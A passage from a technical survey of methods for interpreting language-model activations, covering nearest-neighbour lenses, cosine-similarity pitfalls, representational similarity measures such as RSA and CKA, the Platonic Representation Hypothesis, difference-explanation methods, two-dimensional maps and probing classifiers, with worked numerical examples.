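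To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues rated 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4%. They would have agreed on about 51% by chance, which gives a Cohen's κ of (0.844 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is substantial agreement, although the raters had also designed the method.

The standard for counting a visual token as interpretable was fairly low. The judge accepted about 12% of the tokens from a connector that Krojer and colleagues had barely begun to train. It accepted about 38% from a connector they trained only to help answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, though the words it accepted were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The 68% figure therefore includes some readings that convey very little. The ranking of the three methods is more reliable, because the same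 judge scored them all in the same way.

Krojer and colleagues also trained a tuned lens on visual tokens for four of their models. It did slightly better than the logit lens on one and worse on the other three. The older lenses do badly on images partly because they return likely next words. When an image contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" or "potato".

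Comparing visual tokens with stored activations also helps explain why the embedding lens did poorly. Visual tokens entering the language model tend to resemble text activations from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, more than those from its early layers. Krojer and colleagues found this even with an image encoder trained without text. Schwettmann and colleagues' vectors may therefore have carried readable content that could not be found by comparing them with the embedding table, though nobody has tested this on GPT-J.

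These percentages don't measure how well LatentLens works on ordinary text. The judge could compare each word with an image patch, but an activation from pure text has no patch. At "bank" in the fishing sentence, a judge could only compare "shore" with the sentence. "Shore" might fit the sentence even if the activation did not encode it, and an activation might encode an inference the sentence doesn't state. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the words they read out affect what the models do.

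### Using the model's own reading circuits

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (September 2026), Feucht, Krojer and colleagues found a way to read visual tokens without stored sentences. They started with attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part that each move information between positions in their own way. They scored every head by how strongly it promoted the right word when a model transcribed a word printed on an image. Disabling the top 10% of heads left the model unable to transcribe.

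These heads turned out to do more than read print. When the researchers forced them to attend to a patch showing a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers". The verbalization lens uses this behaviour. Each head multiplies the activations it attends to by a fixed matrix, and the researchers added up the matrices of the top heads to get a single matrix L. The reading is then

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Lh))

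This method has the same form as the J-lens, but its matrix comes from particular heads instead of an average over everything the later layers do. It gives readable words from the point where the image enters the language model.

Feucht and colleagues compared their lens with LatentLens using the same kind of judge. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B their lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher on average across layers, and on the other models the two scored about the same. They also showed that the directions affect a model's behaviour. When they replaced the direction for "ant" in an image's activations with the one for "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a green plant stem. The description kept some of the ant's appearance, giving the iPod a "glossy, reddish-brown finish".

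The lens locates objects less well. Feucht and colleagues measured how closely the patches where it detected an object matched the object's true area, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the lens scored 0.19 and the plain logit lens scored 0.16. They suggest that some patches hold information about the whole image. If so, a word read from one patch does not always describe what is in that patch.

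### Concepts longer than one token

Lenses that use the vocabulary can return only single tokens. For a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens gives "black", which could be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". The concepts a lens can show also depend on the tokeniser. The invited review describes Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" that appeared in Qwen's J-lens readings on ambiguous sentences. An English vocabulary would have no single token for that phrase.

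*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes Concept Lens, a method that makes a new list of candidates for each activation. It takes tokens from a J-lens or R-lens reading as possible first tokens, and the model completes them into phrases with the original prompt as context. Each phrase is then inserted into a fixed text that contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on that sentence, minus what they usually contain, give a vector for the phrase. Concept Lens converts this vector to the layer under study, then ranks the phrases and ordinary vocabulary tokens together by how well they match the original activation.

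The researchers tested Concept Lens on five models, with 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. The concept reached the top ten at one or more middle layers for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. An older method that uses a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%, mainly because its 38,400 entries included only about a quarter of the right answers. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens, which suggests that most failures occur because the right phrase is missing from the candidates rather than scored too low.

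The candidate phrases may reflect the prompt more than the activation, since the models completed the full concept in 89.9% of cases when given the prompt and the right first token. To separate the two influences, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced the activation with one from a paired prompt about a different concept. The ranking shifted towards the other concept, as expected if the score depends on the activation.

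They also built a test with known answers. They took 500 words that are normally single tokens, split each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived a vector from the pieces. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, the closest J-lens direction was the original word's. Averaging the two pieces' directions worked at most 66.8% of the time. This shows that the method builds good vectors for phrases, but the researchers acknowledge that a model may answer a prompt without ever representing the concept they expected.

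Longer phrases can convey things that a single token hardly could. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent and a contradictory version of a puzzle. The reading favoured "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. Verbalisers, which are language models that write about an activation, can produce whole sentences, but a plausible sentence may not match what the activation contains.

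### How neighbours mislead, and what helps

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a result, even when nothing in the collection resembles the activation. Cosine similarity can be high for reasons unrelated to meaning, so a high value doesn't guarantee a good match.

Activations often lie in a narrow cone, so any two of them point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Kawin Ethayarajh, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), found that even randomly chosen words have a cosine close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. An offset shared by all activations is enough to produce this effect. Adding 10 to the first number of each vector in the "bank" example gives (12, 1, 2) for the fishing "bank", (11, 2, 2) for "shore" and (12, −2, 1) for the borrowing "bank". The cosine between the fishing "bank" and "shore" rises from 0.89 to 0.995, and the cosine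 between the two senses of "bank" rises from 0.44 to 0.97. "Shore" is still closer to the fishing "bank", but 0.97 no longer indicates a close match. Subtracting the average activation before comparing removes such an offset. Without that step, a cosine is informative only when compared with the typical value for unrelated words.

A few dimensions with very large values can distort the cosine more. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), found that one to three "rogue dimensions" often dominate the cosine in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that these are not the dimensions that matter most to the models' behaviour. Suppose the first number goes up by 10 for both uses of "bank" but down by 10 for "shore". The cosine between the fishing "bank" and "shore" then falls to −0.89, so a single dimension has reversed the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend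 standardising (z-scoring) each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary by a similar amount.

Hubs are reference vectors that are close neighbours of almost everything. In the example with the shared offset, the vector (1, 0, 0) would have a cosine of 0.98 with both uses of "bank", which is higher than the cosine between them. Whatever label it had would rank high for both uses.

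In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced LatentLens's worst results to hubs. For three of the existing models, a few stored activations were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, regardless of what the image showed. Z-scoring the visual tokens and the stored text activations separately removed the hubs, and the share of interpretable tokens then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% in every layer. Before the correction, two of the three models had averaged only 33% to 35%. One of these was LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where Feucht and colleagues had measured their 40.5-point lead in September, so hubs probably account for much of that lead. The overall figure of 68% includes the uncorrected results, so it is probably too low for the corrected method.

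Even after standardising, a cosine may not be meaningful, because its value can depend on arbitrary choices in training. Harald Steck, Chaitanya Ekanadham and Nathan Kallus showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) for simple linear models that recommend products. These models predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Tripling the first number of every item vector and dividing the first number of every user vector by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the two items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Some training objectives score both versions equally. The proof doesn't cover transformers, but it is a reason to test a reading by changing the activation and observing the output, as Gurnee, Feucht and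 Gong and their colleagues did.

The reference collection also limits what a reading can contain. Visual Genome captions mostly name objects, and nouns make up 45% to 50% of the words that LatentLens returns. Krojer and colleagues warn that this share may reflect the captions more than the visual tokens, and that specialised scientific images may get poor descriptions.

A larger collection improves the judge's scores less than one might expect. In tests on three models, LatentLens scored 58% with 0.1% of the stored activations, 67% with 1%, and 72% with all of them. But a reading passed with only one related word out of five, so these scores don't measure how precise the descriptions were. When Krojer and colleagues examined 50 successful readings by hand, the words before the matched token improved the description in 64% of cases and misled in 8%. A small collection has fewer such contexts,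 so its readings may pass the judge but lose much of the detail that distinguishes LatentLens from a list of single words.

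## Comparing whole similarity structures

A nearest-neighbour search describes one activation, while a model's similarity structure involves every pair of inputs. Researchers therefore usually study this structure by running two models on the same sentences and measuring how well their similarity structures agree. The result does not describe any single direction.

### Representational similarity analysis

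Two models' activations can't be compared number by number. One model may have 768 numbers per token and the other 4,096, and even in models of equal size the hundredth number has no fixed meaning. In 2008, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to address a similar problem with brain recordings. RSA compares the distances between inputs within each set of recordings instead of the recordings themselves, and it can be applied to language models too.

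1. Run both models on the same sentences.
2. Get one vector per sentence from each model, usually by averaging the activations of its tokens at one layer.
3. For each model, calculate the distance between every pair of sentences. The resulting table is the model's distance matrix.
4. Rank the distances within each model from smallest to largest, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks.

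A common distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two vectors, which equals their cosine distance after subtracting each vector's average from its entries.

The four sentences (1) "They fished from the bank", (2) "They fished from the shore", (3) "They borrowed from the bank" and (4) "They repaid the loan" form six pairs. The comparison below uses invented distances for two models.

| Pair | Distance in model A (rank) | Distance in model B (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
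|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 (1) | 0.3 (2) | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 (2) | 0.7 (4) | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 (3) | 0.2 (1) | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 (4) | 0.4 (3) | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 (5) | 0.8 (5) | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.1 (6) | 0.9 (6) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. For m pairs without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1))

which here is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. A score of 1 would mean that both models rank all the pairs in the same order, and a score near 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

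Model A groups the sentences by meaning, with fishing on one side and money on the other, while model B groups them by shared words, so its closest pair is the two "bank" sentences. Most readers would call this the main difference between the models, but they could not infer it from the score of 0.71, which suggests fair agreement.

RSA also counts every pair equally, and in a large collection almost all pairs are far apart. A set of 1,000 sentences has 499,500 pairs, and at most 10,000 of them (2%) link a sentence to one of its ten nearest neighbours. Two models could differ on most of these neighbour pairs and still get a high score.

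### CKA and shared neighbours

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, has become a standard alternative. Let X hold one model's activations, with one row per input, and let Y hold the other's, after subtracting the average row from each. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two tables, each listing one model's dot products for every pair of inputs. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

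CKA uses the dot products themselves, not their ranks, so the largest ones dominate the score. Suppose four sentences have the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) in one model, and (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, −1) and (−10, 1) in the other. The first number might separate water from money in both models, while the second encodes tense in one and politeness in the other. CKA is then 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999, although it would be 0 if computed on the second numbers alone.

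Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at close pairs. For each input, it takes the k nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both lists:

overlap = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

With k = 1, the four sentences score 0.5. Sentence 2 has sentence 1 as its nearest neighbour in both models, and sentence 4 has sentence 3, but the other two sentences have different nearest neighbours in the two models. The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, or on any vectors beyond the k-th nearest. Hubs, which are vectors close to almost all the others, can also fill many of the places in a neighbour list.

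*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) adds a measure of the overall layout that also disregards exact distances. The method builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. It then counts the links that the two trees share. In the example, both trees link 1 with 2, 1 with 3, and 3 with 4, so they share all three links and the score is 1. The same six distances give 0.71, 0.5 or 1, depending on the measure.

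### Whether models are converging

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their similarity structures converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from text and others from images. Much of the recent work with these measures concerns this claim. If it is right, an explanation of how one model arranges its inputs should largely apply to others.

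Huh and colleagues tested this across text and images using Wikipedia images and their captions. They ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, then measured how often the captions nearest to a given caption belonged to the images nearest to its image. The overlap with vision models was higher for better language models. However, it reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

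*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that part of the trend comes from the measures. Wider models can have a higher CKA by chance, because even unrelated vectors have a high CKA when there are few inputs and many dimensions. For two independent sets of 1,024 random vectors with 4,096 numbers each, it is about 0.8. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

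Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that only 5% of the results exceed. The calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score. If τ were 0.6, a raw score of 0.7 would become 0.25, and anything below 0.6 would become 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances or the overall geometry. They find no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size, although the remaining correlation of 0.45 with capability is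 still some trend.

You and colleagues dispute the contrast between local and overall structure. Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap considers only close pairs and ignores exact distances. Their spanning trees cover the whole collection but also ignore distances, and agreement between the trees generally rose with capability too, even after calibration. When they also required the lengths of shared links to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened, both among neighbours and across the trees. So the models seem to be converging at both scales on which inputs belong together, but much less on how far apart those inputs are. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the related point that the original hypothesis requires the strongest kind of agreement, while its main evidence, neighbour overlap, measures one of the weaker kinds.

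Items counted as neighbours may not be very similar. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the collection, which often just means items from the same broad category. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 as the collection grew. With more candidates, a vision model can find a car photographed in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both are good matches, but they are different cars. When they increased the number of neighbours, k, with the size of the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the agreement held steady.

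### Where language models agree and disagree

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 language models with one another. Half are BERT-style models, and the rest range from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, so none is near the current frontier. Wu and Khosla averaged each sentence's activations in the second-to-last layer and subtracted the overall average before measuring distances.

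They introduced neighbourhood-weighted RSA to compare close and distant pairs on one scale. It ranks all the distances as usual, but calculates the correlation only over pairs in which one sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. With k = 1, three pairs from the four sentences qualify. Their ranks are 1, 2 and 3 in model A and 2, 4 and 1 in model B, so the correlation is −0.33, compared with 0.71 for ordinary RSA. If k is large enough to include every pair, the result is the same as ordinary RSA.

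On 10,000 sentences from the web, agreement over all pairs was about 0.53. Agreement was near 0.10 when k was 50 (0.5% of the collection) and about 0.31 when k was 20% of the collection. The models therefore broadly agree on which sentences are far apart, but agree much less on how to order the sentences that are close.

The figure of 0.10 probably overstates the disagreement. Correlations tend to shrink when they cover a narrow range of values, and the selection rule includes, by design, pairs that are close in one model and distant in the other. Wu and Khosla show that the method doesn't always favour the larger scale, using simulated data that score 1.00 among close neighbours and only 0.14 overall. They also found the same pattern with a graded version that gives most weight to pairs that are close in both models. These checks support the finding that the models agree less about close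 neighbours than overall, though the size of the gap is less certain.

Koepke and colleagues found much higher agreement on fine detail when they compared six large language models on captions of images from the same ImageNet category. RSA within these categories was between 0.94 and 0.98. None of the six was a small BERT-style model, and captions within a category are not necessarily each other's nearest neighbours. Language models can therefore agree closely on detail, at least for some models and texts.

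Wu and Khosla's results also do not contradict those of Gröger and colleagues, who asked whether neighbour overlap rises with capability. The overlap can be low and still rise as models become more capable.

Wu and Khosla then grouped sentences by linguistic similarity instead of by closeness in the model. They had one AI model write 150 groups of 50 sentences for each of five kinds of similarity, and another check them. RSA averaged 0.48 across the 150 anchor sentences, one from each group. Within groups, it averaged 0.52 for sentences that posed the same task, 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning, 0.46 for sentences that shared a discourse context, 0.44 for sentences that differed only in the people or things involved, and 0.33 for sentences that shared a syntactic form but not their content words. So two models that arrange varied sentences alike may arrange sentences with the same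 grammar rather differently. Their similarity structures match about as well for paraphrases of one sentence as for unrelated sentences, which shows that sentences a linguist would group together are not always close together inside a model.

They also used counterfactual RSA to test which properties of a sentence the agreement depends on. Model A's distances are between original sentences, while each of model B's is between one original sentence and an altered version of another. If model B's representations don't depend on the altered property, its distances hardly change and the score stays the same.

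Of the four changes of meaning, changing the logical scope reduced RSA the most, from 0.43 to 0.18. An example is changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Swapping who did what (changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president"), reversing the order of two sentences and rearranging an embedded clause made almost no difference. The method may partly explain why the swap had less effect than the logical change, because the swap only reorders the words and averaging over tokens blurs their order, whereas the logical change replaces a word. But Wu and Khosla point out that the effect of logical scope grows through the middle layers, so it probably reflects more than the replaced word.

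Scrambling the word order lowered the agreement between models. In a separate set of sentences, RSA was 0.47 when both models received the original, 0.44 when one received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one received the same words scrambled. But RSA was still 0.31 when both models received shuffled lists of made-up words, so some of the agreement between language models must come from something other than the meaning of sentences.

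Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give another reason for caution. CKA averaged 0.86 between untrained models with random weights, but 0.61 between trained models. They also gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. CKA was higher on the problems that most models got wrong (0.90) than on those that most got right (0.83), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Each group had only about 200 problems, so the chance level that Gröger and colleagues describe may account for much of both figures. Neighbour overlap, which is hardly affected by this, was also higher on the problems that most models got wrong (0.65 against 0.58).

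### Finding what two models disagree about

A similarity score measures how much two models differ, but not in what way. A score of 0.71 could mean that one model groups sentences by topic and the other by vocabulary, or that one of them fails to distinguish French from Spanish.

*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes RDX, a method for showing how two image models disagree. RDX looks for groups of images that one model places close together and the other does not, and displays each group as a grid.

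The method first replaces distances with ranks. For each image, it ranks all the other images by distance in each model, so that the nearest has rank 1. Let a be the rank of image j as a neighbour of image i in model A, and b its rank in model B. The difference score is

G = tanh(γ × (a − b) / min(a, b))

A negative score means the images are closer in model A. The tanh function keeps the score between −1 and 1, and γ, which the researchers set to 0.05 or 0.1, controls how quickly the score approaches those limits.

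Dividing by the smaller rank makes the function locally biased, meaning that it gives more weight to pairs that are close in at least one model. Kondapaneni and colleagues compare a pair ranked 500 in one model and 600 in the other with a pair ranked 1 and 101. The ranks differ by 100 in both cases, but the first pair is distant in both models, while the second pair are nearest neighbours in one model and not especially close in the other. With γ = 0.1, the formula gives the following.

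| Rank in A | Rank in B | (a − b) / min(a, b) | G | Affinity, exp(−5G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 101 | −100 | −1.00 | 148 |

The last column shows each score converted to an affinity, a positive number that is large when the images are similar only in model A. Pairs with equal ranks in both models have an affinity of 1. The second pair's affinity is about 134 times the first's, although plain subtraction would have given both pairs the same value.

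Next, spectral clustering divides the images into groups with high internal affinity. The method makes one extra cluster and discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which mostly contains images that the two models represent similarly. From each remaining cluster, it picks the image with the strongest links to its neighbours and shows it with those neighbours in a three-by-three grid. Swapping the two models gives the groups that appear only in model B.

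In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. They compared a version saved during the first round of training, which had 94% accuracy, to the final version, which had 98%. They first tried a standard approach, splitting each version's activations into a few components and showing the images with the highest values on each. The grids for the two versions were practically the same, because the images with the highest values are the clearest ones, which both versions handle well, and the versions differ on the uncertain ones. The RDX grids showed 3s, 5s and 8s in particular handwriting styles that the earlier version placed together and the final version kept apart. For the opposite comparison, they showed groups of difficult 3s and 5s that only the final version had sorted correctly.

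Kondapaneni and colleagues also measured how often the images in a grid were closer together in one model than in the other, and RDX scored higher than all the alternatives. That comparison favours RDX, because it chooses its images by almost the same criterion. The tests with known differences are stronger evidence. In one, the researchers described photographs of birds by scores for 112 concepts, then compared this full version with one that lacked the score for spotted wings. The RDX grid for the reduced version mixed birds with and without spots, while the grid for the full version showed only spotted wings. The standard approach produced matching grids for the two versions, and they were unrelated to spots.

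The method compares every image with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of images, and the researchers used no more than about 5,000. It also has to split gradual properties such as roundness into separate groups. The researchers left text to future work. In *Representational Difference Distillation*, Mugisha and Irakiza (2026) reproduced the digit comparison and used the same kind of scores to train a small image network to imitate a larger one, adding 1 to the divisor in the formula. Their experiments also used images.

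### Replacing the grid in text

The arithmetic of RDX isn't specific to images. A researcher could run two language models on 5,000 sentences and obtain clusters of sentences that only one of the models represents as similar. Interpreting the clusters would be the difficult step, because nine sentences are much harder to take in than nine images.

One substitute is to cluster words instead of whole sentences. In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues grouped BERT's activations for words in context, so the same word could fall into different clusters in different sentences. They then had people label the clusters. A word cloud can show the words in a cluster, and a reader can take it in almost as quickly as a grid of pictures.

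Garg, Yu and Sajjad test such displays in *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*. Their tool, CLVQ-VAE, assigns each activation to one entry in a learned dictionary, and learns the entries by predicting a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. This groups words such as "great", "awesome" and "superb" together. People who saw only a group's word cloud, without the review or its label, guessed the model's decision correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% when the groups came from ordinary clustering. Four AI judges, who also saw the review and the model's prediction, preferred the tool's explanation about two thirds of the time.

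Word clouds can also reveal mistakes. One review praised an actor's impersonations, but the model relied on a group of imitation words such as "parody" and "fake" and classified the review as negative. The test shows that the groups are informative about a model's decisions, but guessing a verdict from a cloud of praise words is fairly easy. It would be harder with groups that have no obvious connection to a verdict. The test also covers one model at a time, not the differences between two.

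*BehaviorBox* (2025) compares two language models using groups of words in context. It describes each word by 770 numbers. A separate model, Longformer, produces 768 of them, and the other two are the probabilities that the compared models gave to the word. Groups based on these numbers can show where one model predicts better than the other, for instance on a certain kind of word in a certain kind of sentence. But the similarity structure comes almost entirely from Longformer, so the groups explain a difference in the two models' performance, not in their internal arrangements.

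The other substitute is to have a language model describe how two sets of texts differ, as Zhong and colleagues did in 2022. In their system, a language model receives samples from both sets and proposes descriptions of the difference, and a second step checks how often each description holds on a larger sample. The check matters because a fluent model can find a plausible difference between almost any two small samples of text. Suppose the model proposes two labels for a cluster of banking sentences. "Has a formal tone" holds for 80% of the cluster and 75% of the other sentences, while "mentions repaying money" holds for 60% and 5%. The second label is better because it separates the two sets by 55 percentage points rather than 5, though it doesn't apply to 40% of the cluster.

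A checked description can still name the wrong property. For example, it might name repayment when the model grouped the sentences by their grammar. To find out which property the model used, a researcher would need new sentences that have one property without the other, much as Wu and Khosla altered one property at a time.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) avoids the need for labels by building vectors from answers to yes-or-no questions. In its example, questions about shared subjects such as education and medical care get a yes for both texts, while questions about specific numerical thresholds or unsafe conditions get a yes for only one of them. The differences between two texts are the questions with different answers, which makes the comparison easy to read. However, the method explains the new vectors, not the activations of an existing language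 model, whose dimensions aren't defined by questions.

### Two-dimensional maps

A map shows a whole similarity structure at once, with each input as a dot. The separate clusters for the senses of "bank" in BERT came from such a map. But no flat map can preserve all the distances between activations. Four unrelated sentences can easily be equally far apart in a model, but at most three points on a flat map can be, so the map must draw some pairs closer together than others. Methods for drawing maps differ in which distances they preserve best.

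Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and plots each activation's position on them, discarding everything else. If two activations were (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, −2) and the map kept the first two numbers, they would land on the same spot despite being 4 units apart. The projection can shrink distances but never stretch them, so dots that are far apart on a PCA map are also far apart in the original space, but dots that overlap may not be close. The share of the variance that the two axes account for indicates how much the map leaves out.

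t-SNE keeps neighbours together instead. It turns the distances around each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then moves the dots on the page until their probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. It adjusts to how crowded each region is, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. UMAP links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours and arranges the dots so that linked points stay close. Both methods are good at revealing groups, but the gaps between groups mean little, and when the number of neighbours is set low, even random data can appear to form clumps.

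The researcher chooses the number of neighbours. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) uses UMAP to map texts that language models wrote with little prompting. To check the result, the researchers redrew the map with vectors from a different embedding model, and changed the number of neighbours from 5 to 8 to make the two maps easier to compare by eye. The main patterns remained, such as the concentration of one model family's texts on religion. But a reader who saw only the second map could not have known that the researchers chose the setting for how the map looked.

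A map can also show each model as a dot. Huh and colleagues used UMAP to plot 78 vision models, with the distance between two models equal to −log of their neighbour overlap, so an overlap of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.69 and an overlap of 0.1 gives 2.3. The more capable models appear together, which fits the convergence the researchers had measured directly. The map is easier to grasp than a table of 3,003 pairwise scores, but any flaws in the scores affect the map too, and UMAP adds distortions.

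Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap can also test a map of the activations. For each input, a researcher can count how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the full activation space are also among its ten nearest neighbours on the map. If the overlap is low for the inputs in a cluster, the cluster may exist only on the map.

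## Probes: testing whether a named property can be read out

To use a probe, a researcher first names a property, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank or a business, then trains a small classifier to predict it from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations carry information about the property. Similarity scores and maps, by contrast, leave the researcher to work out what separates one group of inputs from another.

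Most probes explain the direction along which a property varies. A probe can also be applied to a single activation to read that one property from it. The structural probe recovers grammar and explains how a model arranges the words of a sentence relative to one another.

### Training a probe and judging its accuracy

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a property and label a set of texts, or words within texts, for it.
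2. Run the language model on the texts without changing its weights, and store the activations from one layer.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Measure its accuracy on texts that were not used in training.
5. Repeat for the other layers.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For two classes, such as water and money, it is

P(water) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

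Here h is the activation, and training sets the direction w and the constant b. Suppose training gives w = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.9. The fishing "bank" with activation (2, 1, 2) scores 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, which σ turns into a probability of 79%. The borrowing "bank" with activation (2, −2, 1) scores −1.3, or 21%. With more than two classes, the probe is softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A has one row per class.

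A probe's accuracy means little unless we know what a classifier could score without the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT. The probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right for 93.5% of words, and the probe for broad parts of speech was right for 92.3%. But most words aren't part of a name, so always choosing the most common label would score 86.1% on named entities, compared with only 31.8% on parts of speech. The named-entity probe therefore removed (93.5 − 86.1)/(100 − 86.1), or 53%, of the errors this strategy makes, while the part-of-speech probe removed 89%. This makes the part-of-speech result much stronger evidence that the property can be read from the activations, even though the two accuracies are about equal.

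### Drawing a parse tree from activations

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. For example, in "They fished from the bank", one common scheme links "They" and "from" to "fished", "bank" to "from", and "the" to "bank". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "They" and "bank" are three links apart.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the activations of a sentence's words reproduce these distances. Their probe is a matrix B, the same for every sentence, that defines a squared distance between words i and j:

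d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

They trained B on sentences that linguists had parsed, to make the squared distances match the numbers of links as closely as possible. If B placed "They" at (0, 0), "fished" at (1, 0) and "from" at (1, 1), the squared distances would be 1 for each linked pair and 2 for "They" and "from", the same as the numbers of links in the tree. Squaring helps because the ordinary distance between "They" and "from" would be only 1.41.

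To draw the tree for a new sentence, a researcher computes all the distances and links the words by their minimum spanning tree. Hewitt and Manning print the linguists' tree above the sentence and the recovered tree below it, so a reader can compare the two without any exemplars. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes syntactic probes as a visualisation method.

A minimum spanning tree exists for any set of points, so getting a tree is not by itself evidence that BERT represents syntax. The probe recovered 82.5% of the correct links between words from the best layer of BERT-large, while linking every word to the next one would recover 48.9%. The best baseline, which used context-free word vectors passed through a layer with random weights, scored 59.8%. The probe's margin over that baseline is evidence that training gave BERT an arrangement resembling parse trees.

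In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined where such probes fail on BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The probes tended to link words that were close together in the sentence. In simple sentences padded with adverbs, accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points when the verb came three words after its subject. For the most deeply nested links, the probes did no better than plain distances between the activations. Word predictability made little difference, so the probes were probably not just linking words that often occur together.

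### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe can be accurate even if the activations don't represent the property in any organised way. A large enough probe could memorise that "river" is a noun and "borrowed" is a verb, and would then need the activations only to identify the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used in the real task, so "bank" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

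They compared linear and nonlinear probes on activations from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. The nonlinear probes had the form softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

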